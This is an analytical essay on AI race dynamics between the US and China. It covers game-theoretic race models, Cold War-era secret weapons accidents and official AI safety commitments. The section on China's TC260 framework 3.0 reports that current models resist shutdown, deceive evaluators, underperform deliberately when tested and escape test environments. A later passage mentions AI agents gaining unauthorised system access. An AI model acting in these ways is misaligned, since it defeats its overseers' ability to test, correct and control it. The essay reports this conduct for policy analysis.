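In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners and mostly doesn't do so. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, including the formula Δ/e. The harm done by information also depends on decisiveness. In the paper's plotted example, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is high, and safer when it is low.

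Decisiveness can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of US output. AI developers who come to believe that more computing power reliably produces better AI systems are in a similar position, and the race model implies that this belief alone makes them less careful.

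Other historical illustrations in the paper are less convincing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. The episode shows that a state which wrongly believes it is behind will speed up, but the model is about precautions, and the episode doesn't show that American engineers took fewer of them with each missile.

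In the basic model, only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both sides run risky tests or release risky systems along the way. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both spend less on it. This version fits AI fairly well because Chinese and American companies both keep releasing new models, so the loser's conduct matters too.

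*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race in which states can wait. Each state's technical knowledge advances by chance through three levels. In every period, a state may deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A state that reaches the top level can deploy without danger, which gives states a reason to wait that the earlier model lacks and changes the conclusion about close races.

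When enmity is high, the most dangerous competitor may be a capable laggard. It will probably lose if it waits, while deploying a system at the limit of its knowledge gives it some chance of winning but also a higher chance of causing a disaster. Once it catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it instead holds off while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up.

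China fits the description of a capable laggard fairly well. Its best models are about half a year behind the leading ones but can do much of the same work. If relations are hostile enough, China is the more reckless side in Stafford and colleagues' model, but only because of its position in the race, and an American government half a year behind would behave the same way. Policies that keep China behind, such as chip controls, might then raise or lower the risk, depending on whether they leave it a capable laggard or a hopeless one. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to widen or narrow the gap. They think reducing enmity may work better, since more enmity never makes a race safer in their model.

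Spending more on safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example from a race model, with low enmity (e = 0.3), both states always deploy their most powerful system if each deployment carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither does. A research advance that cut the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk, because both states would start deploying systems they had previously held back. This is a poor argument against safety research, since further improvements eventually make the race safer. The research also helps if states are already deploying their riskiest systems, as they may be when enmity is high.

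A leader can also trade know-how for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. US-China safety talks could aim for such a bargain, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### Why competitors do not simply stop

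*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when competitors who fear a disaster would stop racing. Two firms advance their technology and can stop at any time but not restart. The chance of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leading system is. A firm keeps going as long as the yearly percentage gain in profits from advancing exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. If another year of advancing would raise profits by 10%, the firm continues when the yearly risk is 5%, but at 15% it would rather stop, provided the other firm stops too.

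When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In one version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact reasonable. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

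The paper is about firms, although a footnote suggests that it may also apply to the United States and China. If so, secrecy matters a good deal, because a government that hides its laboratories can't easily prove that it has stopped, and its rival therefore keeps going. Dictatorships can hide laboratories more easily, but a classified American project would create the same problem for China.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. If each side assumes that the other will deploy anyway, it expects the same loss from catastrophe whether or not it deploys too. Both therefore race as if there were no such risk, however large the catastrophe would be. The argument fails if one side's restraint can change what the other does, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the rival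 sees that restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is also more hopeful, and argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Few experiments have tested whether people behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one in which 338 people played a two-person race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and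 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The game provides some evidence that one competitor's risk-taking encourages others to take risks. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so, with the odds up by 80 to 90% in the fullest analyses. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, as the result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance in one analysis and misses it in another. The setbacks in the game also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models are mostly about disasters that hit everyone.

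All these race models assume that the competitors are racing and that safety work slows them down. The first assumption is doubtful for China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which fits the cautious wording of China's Five-Year Plan. They urge the United States not to provoke such a race. The second assumption is only partly true. A company loses time when it tests an AI system for dangerous behaviour, but customers also value a system that reliably does what they ask. The race models therefore apply best to precautions that customers do not want.

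### What happened in secret programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme gives reason to doubt official promises. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories set up in 1973 and 1974, did much of the research. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax during a wartime mobilisation.

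The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological programme in 1969, but Soviet officials suspected a trick. Their suspicion is much like Fudenberg and Koh's problem of trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project, cited the fear that a rival would catch up as a reason for putting performance before safety.

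On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, that belonged to the defence ministry and not to Biopreparat. According to Alibek, who heard the story from colleagues, workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later interviewed families, visited graves and studied weather records. In a 1994 article in *Science* they identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the accident in 1982 and the deaths above 100, but the year is wrong and the higher toll is less well supported.

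The Kyshtym accident happened at Mayak, the plant in the Urals that made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. The cooling of an underground tank failed, and on 29 September 1957 the 70 to 80 tonnes of nuclear waste inside exploded after drying out. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity, a tenth of which drifted beyond the site. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) Officials moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years, at first without telling them why. The plant had also put almost 3 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa river, from which villagers drank, between 1949 and 1956.

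Hanford, in Washington State, was Mayak's American counterpart and made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. During the war its managers hurried production by dissolving uranium fuel after cooling it only briefly, before much of its radioactive iodine had decayed. Between 1944 and 1947 the plant released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131, which people absorb mainly through milk. Releases fell sharply once operators let the fuel cool for longer and fitted filters. The danger came largely from haste, as the race models would suggest.

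In December 1949, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission arranged a large, deliberate release of radioactive material from Hanford to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Hanford's operators processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 drifted over the region. Nobody warned residents about the release, known as the "Green Run". A federal study of 3,440 people exposed to Hanford's iodine as children later found no clear link between their doses and thyroid disease, so the harm to health remains uncertain. Hanford also still has 177 underground waste tanks, and in 2019 the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining clean-up would cost between $323 billion and $677 billion.

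| Event | What escaped | Amount or known harm | First official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1944–47 | Iodine-131 from hurried plutonium production | About 685,000 curies | 1986, about 40 years later |
| Hanford "Green Run", 1949 | Iodine-131, on purpose | About 8,000 curies | 1986, 36 years later |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Mixed nuclear waste | About 20 million curies, 2 million of them beyond the site | 1989, almost 32 years later |
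| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax spores | At least 66 deaths | 1992, 13 years later |

The amounts do not allow a precise ranking, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days while some of the Kyshtym waste lasts for decades. Still, the Soviet accidents were worse, since one forced thousands of people from their homes and the other killed dozens within weeks, and nothing comparable happened around Hanford. But the last column shows that the US government kept its secrets at least as long as the Soviet government did.

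### Whether authoritarian programmes are less safe

A common argument is that people in a dictatorship don't report faults to their superiors because they may be punished for it. The Soviet nuclear power industry is a good example. In 1983 tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers announced restrictions but never imposed them. In 1986 the same effect helped destroy a reactor at Chernobyl, whose operators did not know about it.

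A similar failure occurred in the United States. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that other operators needed new instructions. The manufacturer had still not sent them in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and part of the core melted. The two countries differed more in how they explained the accidents afterwards. A presidential commission published a critical report on Three Mile Island within about seven months. The official Soviet account of Chernobyl in 1986 put most of the blame on the operators, and Soviet and international experts did not fully set out the design faults until the early 1990s.

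China has had the same trouble with epidemics. In early April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS. A military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to broadcasters that there were far more, and *Time* published his account. On 20 April the government raised the count to 339 and dismissed the minister, then built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week. Organisations everywhere withhold bad news, and authoritarian governments are slower to release it, though they can act fast once it is public. AI programmes would probably follow the same pattern.

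Free newspapers and independent courts can force a careless programme to change, and dictatorships have neither. But journalists and judges can't act on what they don't know, and secrecy protected the Hanford plutonium site from them for some 40 years. Even without full secrecy, the courts achieved little. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent towards people who had lived downwind of its nuclear tests in Nevada, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law shields policy decisions from lawsuits. Pressure from reporters and campaigners was more effective. It helped bring out Hanford's records in 1986, and a binding clean-up agreement followed in 1989.

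Much of the American advantage would therefore disappear if the government moved AGI development into a classified project. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a superintelligence built during a race would be the product of an unaccountable process, even in a democracy. Safety standards can weaken in open programmes too. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), advocates of faster AI development in the United States cite an arms race with China to justify abandoning the risk thresholds that engineers developed for nuclear technology during an earlier arms race.

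Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a different reason, that democracies mind disasters more, and point to the greater care they take to limit casualties in war. Adding this assumption to their model makes races that involve autocracies more dangerous, partly because a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than it would against another democracy. The result depends on the assumption, and democracies have accepted heavy losses when they were in a hurry. Accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War, according to a figure that Stafford and colleagues cite. A democracy that believes its rival is careless also has the same incentive to cut corners, even if the belief is false.

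Other arguments favour authoritarian states. A government with power over its companies can stop them, and Chinese regulators made Baidu wait for months before it opened its chatbot to the public. But they have mostly used this power to control content, finance and leaks of technology, and there is no well-known case of them halting a model for fear of losing control of it. Such power can restrain a reckless company, but it is little use when the government itself is in a hurry. The Soviet government had complete power over Mayak and Biopreparat and let both carry on.

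A ruling party that tolerates no rival might also be especially wary of a machine it could not control. Nuclear history gives this some support. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without asking him if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that someone down the chain of command might act foolishly. Soviet leaders, by contrast, long kept warheads in the custody of units separate from the forces that would fire them. Yet the Soviet Union also developed the "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A ruler who distrusts his officers has a reason to prefer machines, so fear of losing control can lead to more automation as well as less.

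### How far the history applies to AI

Mayak, Biopreparat and Hanford all worked at closed sites for a single government customer. Most frontier AI comes from companies that want customers, and the leading Chinese ones publish their weights, so foreign testers can look for faults that the developer missed or hid. The comparison with Biopreparat fits only a secret state project, and there is no good public evidence that China has one. It would fit better if new export rules led Chinese companies to keep their best models private.

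A secret AI project would be able to hide some failures more easily than past weapons programmes could. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed people along a line downwind of the laboratory, and radioactive fallout stays in soil and milk. If a model deceived its operators inside a closed data centre and they caught it in time, outsiders would have nothing to find. An escape would be harder to contain than the anthrax leak, since people can copy stolen weights without limit, while the Sverdlovsk outbreak was over within about two months.

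The nuclear plants also had time to learn. Hanford's operators reduced iodine releases by trial and error over several years, and a bad year did not destroy the programme or the region. The race models concern a disaster that leaves no chance to try again. The history is probably a fair guide to ordinary AI accidents, such as a faulty system in a hospital or a power grid, but a much weaker guide to a serious loss of control, because no government has yet been through one.

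These programmes are evidence about deliberate harm as well as carelessness. Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk were accidents, but in the Green Run American officials deliberately exposed their own citizens to radiation to gain military intelligence, and Biopreparat deliberately breached a treaty. Better filters would have prevented the Sverdlovsk deaths but would also have made the weapons programme more efficient.

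This evidence does not give an accident rate for either kind of government, because historians know only about the accidents that someone eventually exposed. The Soviet collapse opened archives that might otherwise have stayed shut. China's weapons programmes have had no similar opening, so their public list of accidents may be short because the engineering was good or because accidents were kept secret.

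## What governments have promised on AI safety

Official texts from China, the United States and Russia all endorse human control of AI, but they differ widely in whom they bind and what they require. A law binds companies and usually carries a penalty, while a technical framework may only advise them. A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation. An understanding between two presidents may not be written down at all. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew despite a treaty, so the wording of a promise matters less than whom it binds and what happens if they break it.

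### Loss of control in China's safety framework

China's fullest official text on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee could not rule out in version 1.0, of September 2024, that AI would one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to human survival and raised the possibility of "AI breaking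 loose".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, treats some of this as already under way. The preface warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that people may be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. The committee's list of faults in current models includes taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. A text box cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores.

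In two years, the description of loss of control has changed from a scenario about some future AI to a list of faults in present models. The newer wording is more useful to inspectors because they can test whether a model ignores a shutdown command, but not for a leap in AI capabilities that hasn't happened yet.

The same document calls innovation the "first priority", a ranking that dates from version 1.0. The sentence with that phrase also gives development and safety equal weight and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the end goal, so an official could quote it to argue for either innovation or safety. Under the detailed principles, regulators should tolerate mistakes in new applications, for instance in "sandboxes", where they watch a product closely while its makers try it out. Regulators should also act promptly on risks to citizens' rights, national security or human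 survival. These principles don't settle what an official should do about a profitable model that fails a safety test.

The Chinese word in the framework's title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and TC260 uses it in both senses. TC260 counts foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks because they can cut off chips and software. Remler noted that the 2025 version also covered threats to the social order. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore be promising to prevent loss of control, to protect the chip supply or to keep political order.

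### What Chinese law requires

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignored it would break no law. Its preface describes the aim as consensus on good practice. China's main binding rules on chatbots are the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory, and presumably a ministry, can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without any duty under these rules.

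In a 2025 article in *Science* (summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*), Chinese legal scholars and company experts, including one from DeepSeek, explained that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts research and open-source releases. They suggested more caution with frontier models and asked Chinese developers for more transparent evidence of their safety measures.

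The Five-Year Plan is a directive to officials and does not bind developers. AI Safety in China reports that the planners want stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and ethics guidelines, and "full AI lifecycle risk management", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only concrete dangers they name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, and they repeatedly bring up employment. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly, so the subject has gained importance, but the new one gives little sign that the planners are worried about loss of control.

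The phrase about monitoring, warning and response shows how a leader's remark becomes policy in China. Xi Jinping used it at a Politburo study session in April 2025. That September TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies, and both the Five-Year Plan and version 3.0 of the framework repeat the phrase. The guide, the most practical of these texts, sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, grades them on four levels, and tells companies to form response teams, run drills and notify regulators of serious incidents. The highest level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. According to Concordia AI, the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control. Companies could still use the same response teams and contacts if a model escaped their control.

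China's lawmakers have moved more slowly. In October 2025 they added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which says the state will support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. The article is in a chapter on state support and puts no new duty on developers. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in almost the same words as the year before. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

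The provisions on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, address the worry about control more directly. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and reverse improper behaviour by an agent, and users are to keep the final say over its decisions. CNA's version of the Reuters report calls these provisions rules, while The Straits Times' version, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, calls them guidelines. Neither mentions a penalty. A duty to "improve" an ability is also hard to enforce, since almost any effort satisfies it.

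A planned national standard on agent safety would be much stronger, because Chinese law forbids the sale of products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind. Officials were still drafting it in September. Its value will depend on the tests it requires and on whether it covers agents that a company or ministry builds for its own use.

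In July, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The speech is not legally binding, but the history of the emergency formula suggests that officials will copy the phrase into documents with more force, and ministers were already using similar language in March.

### What Chinese companies have pledged

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and study the safety of frontier systems, especially agents and robots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology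 (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, then asked each company to report on its safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025.

The Chinese pledge has no enforcement mechanism. It also lacks the most useful part of an earlier international pledge, made by companies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and signed by three Chinese companies. Signatories agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Without a stated threshold, a company can keep a promise to test its models and still release any of them, whatever the results. CAICT's request for reports is the best sign that the Chinese commitments were meant seriously, because the ministry behind it has other ways to put pressure on a company that doesn't answer.

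Universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association has made no binding promises. Its members claimed government backing at the launch, but no government representative had publicly endorsed it.

### American promises and opposition to new limits

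No federal law requires American developers to guard against loss of control. In October 2023 President Biden imposed a weaker duty, ordering developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, promised research into how models work and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. These promises cover only what the government will do, and the plan does not require developers to cooperate.

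The main new text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It has the same legal force as the Chinese commitments of 2024. The external auditor is a real addition if it is allowed to see what it requests and publish its findings.

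State law goes further. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user and kills many people or causes great damage as a result. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with revenues above $500 million. Even so, the law is probably the most specific binding rule on loss of control in any of the three countries. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

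American officials say the same abroad. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" international attempts at centralised control of AI. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that need watching.

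Judging by official texts alone, China is ahead of the US federal government on safety investment. It has more documents, they are more detailed, and a mandatory standard is on the way. This comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, because the strictest American rules come from states and American developers publish their own risk policies.

### Russia

Russia has fewer such texts. Its national AI strategy lists security among its principles, and requires officials carrying out the strategy not to allow anyone to deliberately use AI to harm citizens or organisations, and to reduce the risk of bad outcomes. On paper, the first requirement limits selective use more directly than anything in the Chinese texts described above. But the strategy sets no penalty and names no body that a citizen could complain to.

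The other main text is a code of ethics that Sber, Yandex and other Russian organisations signed in October 2021 with government support. Signing is voluntary, and the code covers only civilian uses. It recommends human supervision of every AI system. A short passage on recursive self-improvement advises developers to cooperate in spotting threats from "strong" AI and places questions about the use of such AI under state control. TC260's preface addressed recursive self-improvement five years later.

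Little else in Russian policy deals with loss of control, and neither text contains a test, a threshold or a duty to report incidents. The code would address the danger of strong AI by putting the technology under state control. That may restrain a careless company, but it would also increase the risk of deliberate misuse by removing a possible obstacle to a government that wants to use the technology against someone.

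### Military AI at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats speak about military AI at the UN more often and more warmly than their American or Russian colleagues. In July 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that mankind must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence and has an interest in showing that China would join in. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A year later China's deputy representative warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation.

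China supports a ban on only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for arms-control talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn and change on their own. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so a ban on those terms would still allow almost every system that China, or anyone else, is likely to build.

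Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it joined Belarus and North Korea in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 166 countries supported. The United States voted in favour under Biden, but the Trump administration has since been more hostile to international rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

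In the oldest joint promise, made in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces this to a single round of official talks held that May, after which the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. The promise is easy to keep, since neither country wanted to let software start a nuclear war. It covers only the decision to fire, so AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets could still mislead the people who decide. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes agreed red lines inside those systems and wants Russia, Britain and France to join the promise.

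Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new dialogue on AI, but the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is safety in the sense of preventing misuse by outsiders. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the two presidents met in Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had defined which incidents would call for a message or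 what it would contain.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for using the channel and assign technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. China already tells companies to notify regulators of serious incidents, though its categories omit loss of control. The United States has no federal equivalent. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at the American company Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

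In a speech released on 11 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not say when the alert channel would start or give details of how alerts would work, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted.

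It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November round took place, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

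The most substantial result is known only from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is far weaker because it would not cover smaller actions such as a single drone strike. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Under both, an officer who approves every AI suggestion within seconds would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's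 recommendations unless their governments define which decisions stay in human hands.

Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China, and adds that he gave no details. When NBC asked what the minimum safeguards would be, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

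Russia is not party to any of these commitments. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a declaration on peace, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), but it does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, refined petroleum, international courts and nuclear war, and include a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks.

### Whether a slowdown would protect American dominance

Chinese officials and state media distrust the motives behind some American safety proposals. In September 2026 Amodei, of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. CNA collected three Chinese responses. A China Daily editorial called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times, another state newspaper,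 accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman said fearmongering would only disrupt global governance.

The charge has some merit, since the United States would stay ahead if both sides stopped at their present level. Amodei said the pace of a slowdown should depend on the democracies' lead over China, and he has long supported export controls on chips. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad.

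But Trump has repeatedly refused to slow the industry down, which doesn't fit the charge of a plot by Washington. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also proposes global cooperation, but only as a third step after outside evaluators and coordination within the industry, and that step may never happen. Chinese sources provide the best reply to the accusation of fearmongering. TC260's newest framework describes models that resist shutdown and break into outside systems, in terms similar to those American researchers use, and Tse told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. A proposal can be sensible even if it serves its author's interests. Likewise, China's promotion of open-weight models helps its companies win users abroad and also lets outsiders inspect the models.

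China would probably accept a slowdown only if it met conditions like those set out by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. She wants exchanges to be mutual, limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and open to developing countries. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone defines. Her conditions rule out inspection on American terms, but not joint tests or incident reports.

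### Limits on the state's own use

Nearly all these promises concern human control, and hardly any restrict what the humans in control may do. A surveillance system that obeys its operators perfectly would satisfy Xi's sentence about human control, Bessent's about human judgement and the Russian code's advice on supervision. These texts therefore give almost no evidence that governments won't deliberately misuse AI. They aren't evidence that governments will misuse it either, since limits on the police might be set out in other laws.

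China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies, which must stay within their legal powers and collect no more data than their duties require. They need not tell people about the collection if doing so would obstruct their work. If they break the law, a higher office orders them to correct the violation and the officials responsible are disciplined. Enforcement therefore stays within the state, while the National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help it. TC260's principles make developers, service providers and users responsible for safety and give the government the role of supervisor.

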